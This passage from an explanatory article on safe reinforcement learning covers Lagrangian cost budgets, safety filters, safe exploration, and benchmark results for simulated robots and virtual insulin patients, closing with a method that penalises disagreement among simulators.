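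The right penalty therefore depends on the collision rate, which the designer rarely knows in advance and may differ between the simulator and the workplace. A designer who expects a 1 per cent rate might set λ at 1,000 to be safe. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the shortcut scores 9, so the policy takes it every time and, at 200 episodes a day, hits someone about every five days.

Someone who favours penalties can reply that people already weigh every finite harm against some benefit, whether or not they write the weight down. A factory that runs a robot accepts some risk of injury, and a doctor who prescribes insulin accepts that the patient's blood sugar will sometimes fall too low. Even the minimum separation distance in a standard trades a small risk of collision against floor space and time. Writing the weight down at least lets others challenge it. A penalty can also be larger for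 a crushed hand than for a light touch. When every available action carries some risk, the policy can still minimise the penalty, whereas no action satisfies a strict limit.

This is a good argument for accepting finite risks, but a weaker one for asking the designer to guess λ. With a budget, the designer instead chooses how many collisions are acceptable, and the algorithm works out λ.

### How the multiplier finds the price

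The usual method combines reward and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the "price" of violating the constraint. The algorithm adjusts it during training by repeating three steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, with λ fixed.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost C.
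3. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

If the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises and collisions become more expensive. If it has budget to spare, λ falls.

The shortcut has a 1 per cent collision rate, and the budget in this example is 0.005, or one collision in 200 episodes. λ starts at 0, with a step size of 12,000. The policy takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget by 0.005, so λ rises by 60. The same happens at 60, 120 and 180. At 240 the safe path scores better, so the policy switches to it and stops colliding, and λ drops back to 180. The policy then alternates between the two routes. Over many rounds it takes the shortcut half the time, earns 9 points on average and causes 0.005 collisions per episode.

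No policy can do better within this budget, because taking the shortcut more than half the time would cause too many collisions and taking it less often would earn less than 9. The best penalty is 200, at which the two routes score the same and the Lagrangian also equals 9. When the two values agree, the problem has *strong duality*, or zero duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for CMDPs in general if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with some margin (*Slater's condition*). The result is surprising because the problem isn't convex, so an algorithm that only improves the policy in small steps could get stuck on a poor one.

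The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Total reward and total cost are then both weighted sums of these visit frequencies. Any mixture of two visit patterns is also the visit pattern of some policy, so the patterns form a convex set and any local optimum is also a global one. For small problems with a known model, a linear program can then find the best policy directly. That policy may have to choose at random, as in the example of the shortcut and the safe path.

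In practice, policies are usually neural networks, which can't represent every possible rule. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error in the network's match to an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies that error by 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so the guarantee does not strictly cover these networks.

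In a test of the method, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. It learned to take the longer route without anyone setting the penalty by hand. This supports the main practical claim for Lagrangian methods, though the problem was small enough for a route-finding program to solve exactly.

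The theorem does not apply to a limit of zero collisions, because no policy can cause fewer than zero and so none can meet the limit with a margin. C − d can also never be negative, so the multiplier λ rises with each collision and never falls. If the arm can make collisions ever rarer, for instance by cutting a corner a little less each time, there may be no finite penalty high enough to eliminate them.

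Strong duality can also fail when the budget must hold for the worst simulator in a range, a natural requirement if the real system is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds. The duality gap is zero if the bounds coincide and positive otherwise. When the gap is positive, the Lagrangian overstates how much reward the policy can earn within the budget, and the multiplier that minimises it may not lead to a good policy.

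### What happens before the average settles

In the shortcut example, the algorithm's policy in any one round is either reckless or overcautious. If training stops when λ is 180, the final policy always takes the shortcut and causes twice as many collisions as the budget allows. If it stops at 240, the policy never takes the shortcut and gives up a point per episode. Setting λ to 200 doesn't help either, because every mixture of the two routes then scores the same, including those that exceed the budget.

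Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is general. Strong duality, which the same four researchers had proved two years earlier, gives the right value for the best policy but doesn't always identify the policy itself. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in an area between them. With some fixed weights, the best-scoring policy stays in one region forever. With others, it spends half its time in the area between them, which leaves too little for the two regions. With the only remaining choice of weights, all policies score the same.

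They also ran a standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier together. After about 382,000 runs, the multiplier reached the level at which the policy should switch, but the policy needed roughly 8,000 more runs to relearn its behaviour. The agent neglected one region throughout that delay. On a robot arm, a similar delay would mean thousands of episodes with too many collisions.

One solution is to train a single policy for all values of the penalty weights λ and keep updating λ while the agent works, so that the agent changes its behavior when it falls behind on a requirement. The long-run average provably meets every constraint with probability 1, and all 100 runs met the constraints in a test with four regions. This guarantee is stronger than satisfying the budget only in expectation, because it applies to each long run separately. However, it still allows the agent to violate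 a limit for an hour if its later behavior brings the average back within the limit.

The policy can breach the limit while the multiplier λ is still being adjusted. In a simulator, these breaches harm nobody, and the designer can test the final policy before using it. On a real system, they can cause harm, because λ rises only after they occur. Estimates of the breach rate are also noisy. A robot arm that collides in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision, and λ would then fall.

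### How a safety filter works

A state-wise limit can't wait for an average. The designer needs to know, before each action, whether it could make a breach unavoidable.

A robot moving towards a wall at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², needs v²/2a = 0.25 m to stop. If it is 0.20 m from the wall, it hasn't collided yet, but it can no longer avoid the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the robot in the *safe set*, the states from which it can still avoid a breach, rather than just check that the distance is above zero. For this robot, those are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/2a.

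Suppose the robot is 0.40 m from the wall and the policy proposes to continue at 1 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds. This would leave the robot 0.30 m away, which is enough room to stop, so the filter allows the action. The policy then proposes the same action again, which would leave the robot 0.20 m away, too close to stop. The filter rejects this and brakes, and the robot stops 0.05 m from the wall.

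*Shielding* applies this idea to systems that a designer can describe with a finite number of states. The designer writes the limit in a formal language such as temporal logic, which can express rules like "always" and "until". A program then marks every state that breaches the limit. Next, it marks every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the unmarked states, the shield permits only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

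A *control barrier function* replaces the list of states with a formula, h, that is zero or positive in the safe set. For the robot and the wall, h could be the distance minus v²/2a. The filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(current state)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. At 0.40 m and 1 m/s, h is 0.15. With κ = 0.5, it must be at least 0.075 after the next step. Continuing at full speed would reduce it to 0.05, so the filter intervenes one step earlier than in the simple check. It doesn't have to brake hard, though. It looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition, and here slowing by about 0.5 m/s² is enough. The robot approaches the wall smoothly instead of stopping abruptly at the last moment.

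*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the most thorough of the three and requires the most computation. For each state, it calculates the highest cost the robot will meet later if it acts as well as possible, often assuming worst-case disturbances. The safe set consists of the states where this value stays within the limit. With a hundred grid points for each quantity, the example of the robot and the wall needs 10,000 points, one for each combination of distance and speed. An arm with six joints has twelve quantities, so the same grid would need 10²⁴ points. Neural networks can approximate the values, but in 2024 Zhao, Li and colleagues knew of no neural network method that also bounded the approximation error.

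A designer who lacks the equations can also test each proposed action in a simulator. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes an algorithm that searches in several directions for the nearest action that is safe in a one-step simulation. Other filters learn from recorded data which actions are dangerous. The survey's comparison shows that the guarantee weakens as the designer assumes less. Exact equations or a perfect simulator can support a firm guarantee, while learned models usually support a probabilistic one or none.

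### A filter for insulin

The insulin controller needs the same kind of check. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, the floor is 70, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The most insulin that may be active is:

(180 − 70)/50 = 2.2 units

If 1.5 units are already on board, the filter caps the next dose at 0.7.

Subtracting insulin on board matters because insulin acts slowly. A filter that only capped each dose at 2.2 units could allow three such doses within ten minutes, because glucose might still be about 180 mg/dL at the next two readings. The total of 6.6 units would be enough to lower glucose by 330 mg/dL, far more than the 180 mg/dL the patient has.

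Insulin on board is analogous to the robot's speed. Both result from past actions, and both will carry the system closer to the limit even if the controller does nothing more. The robot can brake, but the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. At 100 mg/dL with 1.5 units on board, the formula predicts a fall to 25 mg/dL, so even a dose of zero would not keep the patient above the floor.

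The calculation does not account for meals, so it may allow too little insulin for someone who has just eaten, while a controller that relies on an announced meal may give too much if the person then skips it. It treats the amount of insulin on board as known, although the pump estimates it from a typical absorption curve. It also assumes that sensitivity to insulin is constant. If exercise makes each unit lower glucose by 70 instead of 50, 2.2 active units bring the patient from 180 to 26. A sensor that reads 180 when glucose is really 150 causes a smaller error, but the patient still ends up at 40.

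### Objections to filters

A designer can guard against these errors by assuming the worst case. If the true glucose might be 150 and a unit of insulin might lower it by 70, the filter should allow only (150 − 70)/70, or about 1.1 active units. The patient already has 1.5, so the pump would give nothing. If the sensor was right and sensitivity was normal, the patient's glucose would settle at 105, which is healthy. But a filter that is this cautious at every decision will often leave glucose high, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

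Caution also reduces robots' performance. Wachi and colleagues note that limits which must hold with probability 1 usually lead to lower reward than limits on averages. A filter can also interfere with learning. If the policy proposes 1 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, the slower action produces the reward. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the faster action, the policy will keep proposing it. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, this distortion makes it hard for the underlying policy to improve.

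Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* that when the model is very uncertain, there may be no action that passes the check. Suppose the robot's brakes might slow it by anything from 0.5 to 2 m/s². In the worst case, it needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 0.6 m from the wall when the uncertainty arises, the filter can't certify any action, even though the brakes will probably stop it in time. The designer has to specify what happens then. Full braking is an obvious choice for a robot on wheels, but not for one that might fall over, and there may be no equivalent for a patient.

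The most serious objection is that a filter's safety depends on the accuracy of its model and sensors. On a wet floor, the robot's brakes might slow it by only 1 m/s². The filter would still let the robot come within 0.30 m of the wall at full speed, and the robot would then hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. An average limit at least counts that collision once it has happened, whereas a filter with a fixed model would allow the same collision the next day.

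This is a reason to measure breaches even when a filter is supposed to prevent them, and to combine the two kinds of limit. In a healthcare example, Kushwaha and colleagues cap every dose and separately limit the patient's probability of death. A filter can check exactly whether a dose is within the cap, but no one can promise more than a probability that the patient will survive.

### Safety while the controller is still learning

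A filter needs some knowledge of the system, which a controller learning from scratch lacks. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced SCPO, state that no method can guarantee a hard state-wise limit during training without some prior knowledge of the dynamics (how actions change the state).

For example, suppose a controller has to press one of two buttons and knows nothing about either. Either button might be the harmful one, so any rule for choosing the first press risks a breach in at least one of the two cases. The controller could avoid this risk by pressing neither, but only if it has prior knowledge that doing nothing is safe.

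*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about filters that a controller learns for itself. A barrier function learned from scratch will probably need many safety violations to become useful, and its safety cannot be proved if the dynamics are a complete black box. In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), Heim, von Rohr and colleagues found that a partly learned safety measure already prevents many failures, but they could guarantee safety only once learning was complete.

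Two papers seem to contradict the impossibility claim. Capone and colleagues describe an algorithm that guarantees safety without a prior model or a backup controller, provided that it samples the system often enough. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) claims safety during exploration using only the system's most recent history, which it describes as the minimum needed to avoid every violation. Both still rely on some knowledge of how fast the system can change. If a physical system can't change much in a millisecond, the controller has time to notice that an action is going wrong and correct it. The faster the system can change, the more often the controller must sample it. The impossibility claim is therefore correct for a controller that knows nothing about the system, but the knowledge needed to guarantee safety may be quite modest.

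A safe starting policy and a limit on how sharply outcomes can change are sometimes enough to keep a controller within a hard limit while it learns. Suppose a dose of 1 unit left a patient's glucose at 120 mg/dL, and the designer knows each extra 0.1 unit lowers it by at most 8 mg/dL. The controller can try 1.5 units, because glucose would fall no lower than 80 mg/dL. It then uses the result to decide how much further it can raise the dose. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a 2017 method of this kind by Berkenkamp and others, which learned to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall. The survey also notes that earlier observations can become invalid if the system changes. A patient's response to insulin, for example, can change with an infection or a different exercise routine.

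*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a learned constraint only has to exclude a "critical set" of the actions that lead to failure, so the controller doesn't have to learn the whole boundary between safe and unsafe actions. If a robot is already too close to a wall to stop, for example, it doesn't matter whether the constraint labels its remaining actions correctly. The controller can therefore explore less, but it still has to identify the critical actions correctly.

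These conditions are easier to meet with robots than with patients. Engineers can weigh an arm's parts, measure its braking and write reasonable equations for its movement. They can run it slowly at first, let it hit a foam dummy, repair it and start again from the same position. The person next to the arm is much harder to model, but sensors can track them many times a second and the arm can usually stop.

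No document specifies how a patient's body will respond to a drug, and data from other patients give only a range. Frequent sampling doesn't help much, because even a glucose reading every second can't show the effect of a dose that hasn't started working. By the time the effect is clear, the controller may have given several more doses. If a trial dose is too high, it harms the patient whose response the controller was trying to learn. The controller therefore needs most of the knowledge that makes learning safe before it gives its first dose.

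## Experiments with simulated robots and virtual patients

A controller can start with no knowledge in a simulator because its collisions and overdoses hurt nobody. Researchers can also repeat the same task as often as they like, with and without enforcing a limit, and count the breaches.

### A cost limit of 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. By 2022 it had become one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Its three robots were Point, which drives and turns on a flat floor; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. In the Goal task, the robot goes to a marked spot, which then moves. In Button it has to touch the right button, and in Push it moves a box to a target.

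The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics engine received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks on current software, added robots and obstacles, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard (a danger zone on the floor), hits a pillar, or touches or moves a fragile vase. Some tasks also have moving obstacles called gremlins.

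Each step in breach usually adds 1 to the cost, and an episode of Goal, Button or Push lasts 1,000 steps. The usual cost limit is 25 (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025, *SB-TRPO*), so a policy can pass as safe while in breach 2.5 per cent of the time. The limit counts steps, not separate contacts, so driving through one hazard for 25 steps adds the same cost as 25 brief knocks against vases. A robot arm held to this standard for 200 episodes a day could be touching someone for 5,000 steps a day.

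Wagner and colleagues argue that a cost limit above zero suits battery use or wear but makes no sense for catastrophic failures. They also object that the limit is partly a tuning setting. A limit of 25 is still reasonable for comparing algorithms, as long as nobody takes "within the cost limit" to mean that the robot could work beside a person.

### What limits cost simulated robots

In *RECREG* (2026)'s comparison on Safety Gym's Goal tasks, the approaches that reduced violations more earned less reward. The unconstrained policy uses DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy inside it. This policy earned the most reward but did little to reduce violations. A Lagrangian version earned less and was still less effective at reducing violations than the two shielded methods, probably because its penalty kept fluctuating. The shielded methods earned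 the least reward.

The result for a Lagrangian method also depends on the starting value of its multiplier. *SHAPO* (2026) tests several starting values and finds a different balance between reward and cost for each. The SHAPO method changes how the policy learns. It improved the balance at every starting value tested and made episodes with very high costs rarer.

SauteRL, one of the algorithms in that comparison, adds the unused part of the cost budget to the state, much like the daily insulin allowance in the earlier example. It had the lowest cost rate of the four baseline algorithms on the easier Goal task with the Point robot. But *SHAPO* leaves it out of the tasks where any cost counts as a breach, because a budget of zero leaves nothing to track.

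For state-wise limits, Zhao and colleagues trained simulated robots with Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), the method that limits the average peak cost plus a multiple k of its variance. They report high rewards and fewer violations than with earlier methods. The mathematical guarantee is looser than those results. The peak stays below the bound with a probability of at least

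1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance the peak can have. If ψ is 1, setting k to 3 guarantees only 90 per cent, and 99 per cent requires a k of about 10. A policy may do much better than its guarantee, but only experiments can show that.

Setting the cost limit to zero creates a hard constraint. Costs can't be negative, so a policy with an expected cost of zero has no chance of a breach. But such a policy is difficult to learn without giving up the task. Wagner and colleagues show how learning with a zero limit goes wrong for constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every policy update within the limit and, if it can't, reduces cost as fast as possible.

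Their abstract example is similar to a robot choosing whether to enter a corridor with a vase in it. If it enters, it reaches the goal by steering well or breaks the vase by steering badly. Suppose the untrained policy enters half the time. Steering better and staying out both reduce the cost, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. The final policy therefore enters at most half the time, although a careful robot could enter every time without breaking the vase.

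Wagner and colleagues' alternative, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, such as 70 per cent. The rest of the update can increase reward, so the robot can learn to steer before it has learned to avoid the corridor. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an ideal version reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible without breaches. Their neural-network version has a weaker guarantee, which covers only small improvements from one policy to the next. On Safety-Gymnasium, they report high safety and strong performance, but not zero breaches.

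Protection doesn't always reduce performance. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tests robots run by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It compares an unconstrained policy, a Lagrangian one and a shielded one. The shielded policy had the lowest collision rates and the highest success rates in nearly all the environments. The results may differ from those of *RECREG* because the tasks differ. A robot that drives through a hazard in Safety Gym can keep collecting reward, whereas one that knocks over the object it should pick up has probably failed.

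In one of these environments, the shielded policy had no collisions in 200 test episodes. A policy with a true collision rate of 1.5 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, and at 200 episodes a day it would average three collisions a day.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) distinguishes the reward lost to a safety limit from the reward lost to enforcing it. According to its theorem, training with a safety filter eventually gives the same task performance as training directly under the hard constraint, provided the filter doesn't block safe actions that the best policy needs. The robot may still get less reward than an unconstrained one, because some of the fastest routes pass through hazards. Any further loss means that the filter is too cautious or the policy hasn't finished learning.

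### The virtual patients

For insulin, the standard test is the Virginia and Padova (UVA/Padova) simulator. It models how the body absorbs meals, how insulin gets from under the skin into the blood, and how insulin and glucose affect each other. It also models the glucose sensor and the pump (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020, *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The version common in RL research has 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children.

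In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal studies of automated insulin delivery, so a team can go from simulation to a trial in people without testing on animals first. The two controllers below ran on Simglucose, an open-source Python version of the simulator. The FDA's decision covered the original software and doesn't automatically extend to Simglucose.

### Proactive guidance and reactive correction

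*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different group than ASCPO. Its policy sets a dose every three minutes using only the past hour of glucose readings, with no information about meals. It is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

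The "proactive guidance" is the reward. It depends on a standard risk index, RI, which is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and rises faster below that value than above it. A reading of 50 has about the same risk as one of 250. Within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the reward is:

(1 − RI/180)²

The controller receives half of this reward outside the range and none below 50, which makes the range a soft constraint. The reward is about 0.92 at a reading of 70 and about 0.46 at 69.

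The "reactive correction" acts after the policy has proposed a dose. It multiplies the dose by:

(G/112.5) × (G/G_prev)²

G is the current glucose reading and G_prev is the one before it. If glucose has fallen from 110 to 100, the module cuts the dose by about 27 per cent. Below 80, the pump gives nothing. The module also reduces doses at night, when low glucose is especially dangerous.

This safety module can increase a dose as well as reduce it. If glucose rises from 170 to 180, the module raises the proposed dose by 79 per cent, however much insulin is already active. The insulin filter described earlier would lower the dose if enough insulin were active. The rule that stops insulin when glucose is below 80 is the only part that resembles a hard constraint, and it limits the dose rather than the glucose.

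Zhao, Chaw and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the 30 virtual patients and tested it for ten days. Adults ate 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day in three meals and a snack, while adolescents and children ate less but more often. Meal sizes varied randomly by up to 20 per cent and meal times by up to 30 minutes. The median patient spent 87.45 per cent of the time in range and 0.75 per cent below 70, or about 11 minutes a day. The worst patient spent 2 per cent below 70, and no patient fell below 50. Clinicians generally aim for more than 70 per cent in range and less than 4 per cent below 70.

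With a PID controller that received the patients' carbohydrate intake, glucose was in range 76.53 per cent of the time and below 70 mg/dL 2.87 per cent of the time. An earlier RL controller had 72.68 per cent in range and 0.73 per cent below 70, but those figures come from another study, whose meals and settings were not identical.

The experiment doesn't show how much the safety module contributed, because Zhao, Chaw and colleagues never tested the controller without it. They tested removing some of the ten techniques they had added to PPO, but only on one virtual adolescent. When they removed all ten, the policy failed to learn, so the good results could come mostly from better training.

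That training took more than 4,000 simulated days per patient, or about eleven years. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues acknowledge that a real patient could not tolerate its frequent treatment failures.

### Planning ahead with a limiter

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, combine PPO with model predictive control. While the policy learns, a second neural network learns to predict the next glucose reading. Once its typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the controller starts to plan ahead:

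1. It simulates 30 possible sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes.
2. It discards any sequence that leads to a dangerous prediction.
3. It gives the first dose of the remaining sequence with the highest reward.
4. If no sequence remains, the safety limiter adjusts the policy's dose.

The article is inconsistent about which predictions count as dangerous. One passage sets the lower threshold at 54 mg/dL, and another sets it at 70 and adds an upper threshold of 250. The limiter uses the same formula as the 2025 controller but stops insulin only below 54, whereas the earlier controller stops it below 80. At a steady 60 mg/dL, the limiter would still allow about half the proposed dose.

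Huang and colleagues trained and tested separate policies for ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, testing for 100 simulated days per patient. Breakfast, lunch and dinner contained 40, 80 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, and meal times varied by up to 15 minutes. For comparison, they ran a standard insulin formula that received the carbohydrate content of each meal in advance. The table combines their two categories of low glucose into total time below 70.

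| Patients | Method | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time below 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Standard formula | 69.85% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Adults | PPO alone | 69.97% | 1.43% | 0.11% |
| Adults | PPO with planning and limiter | 72.51% | 1.62% | 0.10% |
| Children | Standard formula | 66.47% | 7.95% | 1.94% |
| Children | PPO alone | 53.17% | 3.51% | 0.29% |
| Children | PPO with planning and limiter | 55.21% | 3.21% | 0.19% |

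Planning and the limiter together raised time in range by two to three percentage points. Their effect on low glucose was small and inconsistent. Adults spent almost three minutes more per day below 70 mg/dL, while children spent about four minutes less. Huang and colleagues never removed the limiter on its own, so the table doesn't show its effect separately from that of planning.

Even the gain for adults needs caution. The percentages for the glucose ranges should add up to 100, but for adults with planning and the limiter they add up to 98. The missing 2 percentage points are much larger than the change in time below 70 and almost as large as the gain in time in range.

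Huang and colleagues conclude that the standard formula was clearly better for children. It kept them in range for longer, but it also left them below 54 mg/dL for about 28 minutes a day, compared with less than three minutes for the hybrid. A parent might reasonably prefer the hybrid overnight, though it left children above 250 mg/dL for nearly four hours a day.

The short forecast may explain why planning did so little to prevent lows. Most of a dose's effect comes after the 30 minutes that the controller simulates, so a dose can pass the check and still cause a low an hour later. Prediction errors can also build up over the six steps of each forecast.

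### Limiters for robots and for patients

Adding an explicit limiter clearly reduced breaches for the simulated robots. It lowered reward in *RECREG* and came with more successes in most of *ShieldVLA*'s environments. For insulin, neither study shows what effect the limiter had. Running the trained policies through the same simulated days with the limiter on and off would settle this, and it would be easy to do in a simulator, though hard to justify in patients.

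In both domains, a controller can score well on safety by doing very little. For example, a robot can avoid breaking vases by standing still. When Huang and colleagues compared learning algorithms on one virtual patient, SAC kept glucose below 70 mg/dL for only 0.05 per cent of the time, but it did so by giving too little insulin, which left glucose above 180 mg/dL for 65 per cent of the time. A low breach count therefore means little unless the reward or the time in range is also reported.

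A wheeled robot can safely stand still, but a patient can't go without insulin for long. This is probably why both insulin formulas can raise a dose as well as lower it. They are harder to judge as safety devices than a robot's shield, which only has to prevent collisions, because they have to guard against both too much insulin and too little.

The two insulin studies can't be ranked either. The 2025 controller had a better time in range despite larger meals, but it trained for about three times as many simulated days, and the studies used different sensor models. Huang and colleagues report an average, while Zhao, Chaw and colleagues report a median.

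### What simulated trials leave out

Each insulin policy was tested with new meals, but on the same virtual patient and in the same simulator it had trained on. The tests therefore can't reveal errors in the simulator's equations or show how a policy would treat a new patient. The first real person to receive a dose would be a new patient, because the controller would have treated only virtual ones.

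During one simulated day in the 2025 study, the virtual adolescent received the most insulin about half an hour before breakfast. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned the simulator's meal schedule, although it has no clock and would have to infer the time from glucose readings. If they are right, a teenager who sleeps late at the weekend could receive the breakfast dose while still asleep.

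Huang and colleagues tested irregular eating, with varying portions, shifted meal times and random snacks. Time in range stayed above 70 per cent, and with snacks it was 78.81 per cent, compared with 73.33 per cent for PPO alone. But this test covered only one adult, and neither study's scenarios included exercise or illness.

The simulated sensors add measurement error, but neither study tested a sensor that fails. If a sensor stuck at 250 mg/dL, both correction formulas would multiply the proposed dose by about 2.2 for as long as the fault lasted, though the hybrid uses its formula only when planning finds no safe sequence. Lying on a sensor in bed can cause a falsely low reading, and the 2025 controller would then stop insulin that the patient needs.

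Robot benchmarks have similar gaps. The simulations that teach a policy to avoid pillars and vases don't include a person who reaches across the workbench or trips over a cable. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) addresses some of the other gaps by letting researchers disturb the motor commands, the sensor measurements, and the robot's mass and balance. Researchers can repeat the same disturbance for every controller, which makes the comparison fair, but they still have to think of a fault before they can simulate it.

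Tuning can also make results look better than they are. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues used one virtual adolescent for their exploratory experiments, and that patient later had the best result of all 30, spending 99.1 per cent of the time in range. The patient may simply be easy to treat, and leaving it out lowers the median only to 87.0 per cent. But the team also chose its reward and training techniques by testing them in Simglucose, so the other 29 patients were not a fully independent test.

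*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares its method with a rival that deducts points for each violation. For each map, it tries six penalties for the rival and keeps the one with the fewest violations. This favors the rival and does no harm in a simulator, but choosing a penalty this way on a real robot would mean causing collisions first.

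## Experiments on real robots

Choosing a penalty by trial and error takes little effort in a simulator. But on a real robot, a collision can crack a casing or damage a motor, and someone then has to stop the machine, inspect it and reset everything before the next attempt. That person also has to work close to a robot whose behaviour is still changing.

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) reports the number of safety violations while a two-armed robot on a wheeled base practised each cleaning task for 50 minutes. With RLPD, an existing method that combines simulated data with practice on the robot, the robot committed 26 to 37 violations per task, or roughly one every minute and a half. If a person needed two minutes to deal with each violation, the worst task would require 74 minutes of intervention for 50 minutes of practice.

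Training in a simulator avoids long runs on a real robot. Hu and colleagues ran 10 million simulated steps, which would take a real robot nearly twelve days without a break at ten actions a second. But they note that matching a simulator to a real robot and its surroundings can take months of repeated adjustment, and that sponges, marker ink and pouring water remain very hard to simulate well.

### Charging the policy for uncertainty

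A team with an imperfect simulator can train the policy to avoid situations in which the simulator is unreliable. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. The method builds on domain randomization and is meant to produce a policy that stays within its cost budget from the first run on the real robot.

It starts from a bound on how much higher the real cost can be, a version of what theorists call the simulation lemma:

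real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × D

D is the average distance between the next state in the simulators and the next state in reality. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small simulator errors can add a lot to the real cost. Suppose the simulated cost is 3, the budget is 5, and moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 2. If the simulators misplace the robot by 1 centimetre per step, the real cost is at most 3 + 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 4.98, just within the budget. If they misplace it by 2 centimetres, the real cost could be as high as 6.96.

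Ordinary domain randomization ignores the second term and only keeps the average simulated cost within the budget. As and colleagues show that this can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. In a version of their example, a robot has two actions, and either may take it into a zone where it earns reward but also incurs cost. The first action leads there 55 per cent of the time in every simulator and 60 per cent in reality, while the second leads there 50 per cent of the time in every simulator and 55 per cent in reality. If the budget allows the robot to enter the zone 55 per cent of the time, training selects the first action, because it earns more and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the real robot, that action exceeds the budget, and only the second stays within it.

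The remedy is to include the missing term in the cost during training. Ideally, the charge at each step would be proportional to the largest mismatch between any of the simulators and the real robot. Nobody can calculate that without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulators as a stand-in. The penalised cost is:

c̃ = c + λv

To find v, the algorithm gives the same state and action to n simulators with different settings, such as motor strength. It then calculates the variance of their predictions for each component of the next state and adds these variances. The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the policy should be. Unlike the Lagrange multiplier, this λ stays fixed during training.

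Suppose four simulators predict that a car's speed after the next step will be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s. The variance is 0.005, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 0.05. If a sharp turn spreads the predictions to 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 m/s, the variance is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.8. The penalty applies even if none of the simulated cars hits anything.

The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw settings for many simulators and run the current policy in all of them in parallel.
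2. At each step, record the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. Give the same state and action to n further simulators and calculate v from their predictions.
4. Add λv to the recorded cost.
5. Train the policy on these records with any method for CMDPs, keeping the penalised cost within the original budget.

Only steps 3 and 4 are new. In simulated tests, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and using as many as 32 slowed training only slightly.

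The penalty for differences between the simulators' predictions tends to be highest where it should be. For a simulated pole on a cart, the predictions differed most when the motor was pushing and the pole was nearly upright, when a small error can change which way it falls. For a four-legged robot, they differed most around the moments when it stumbled or flipped over.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

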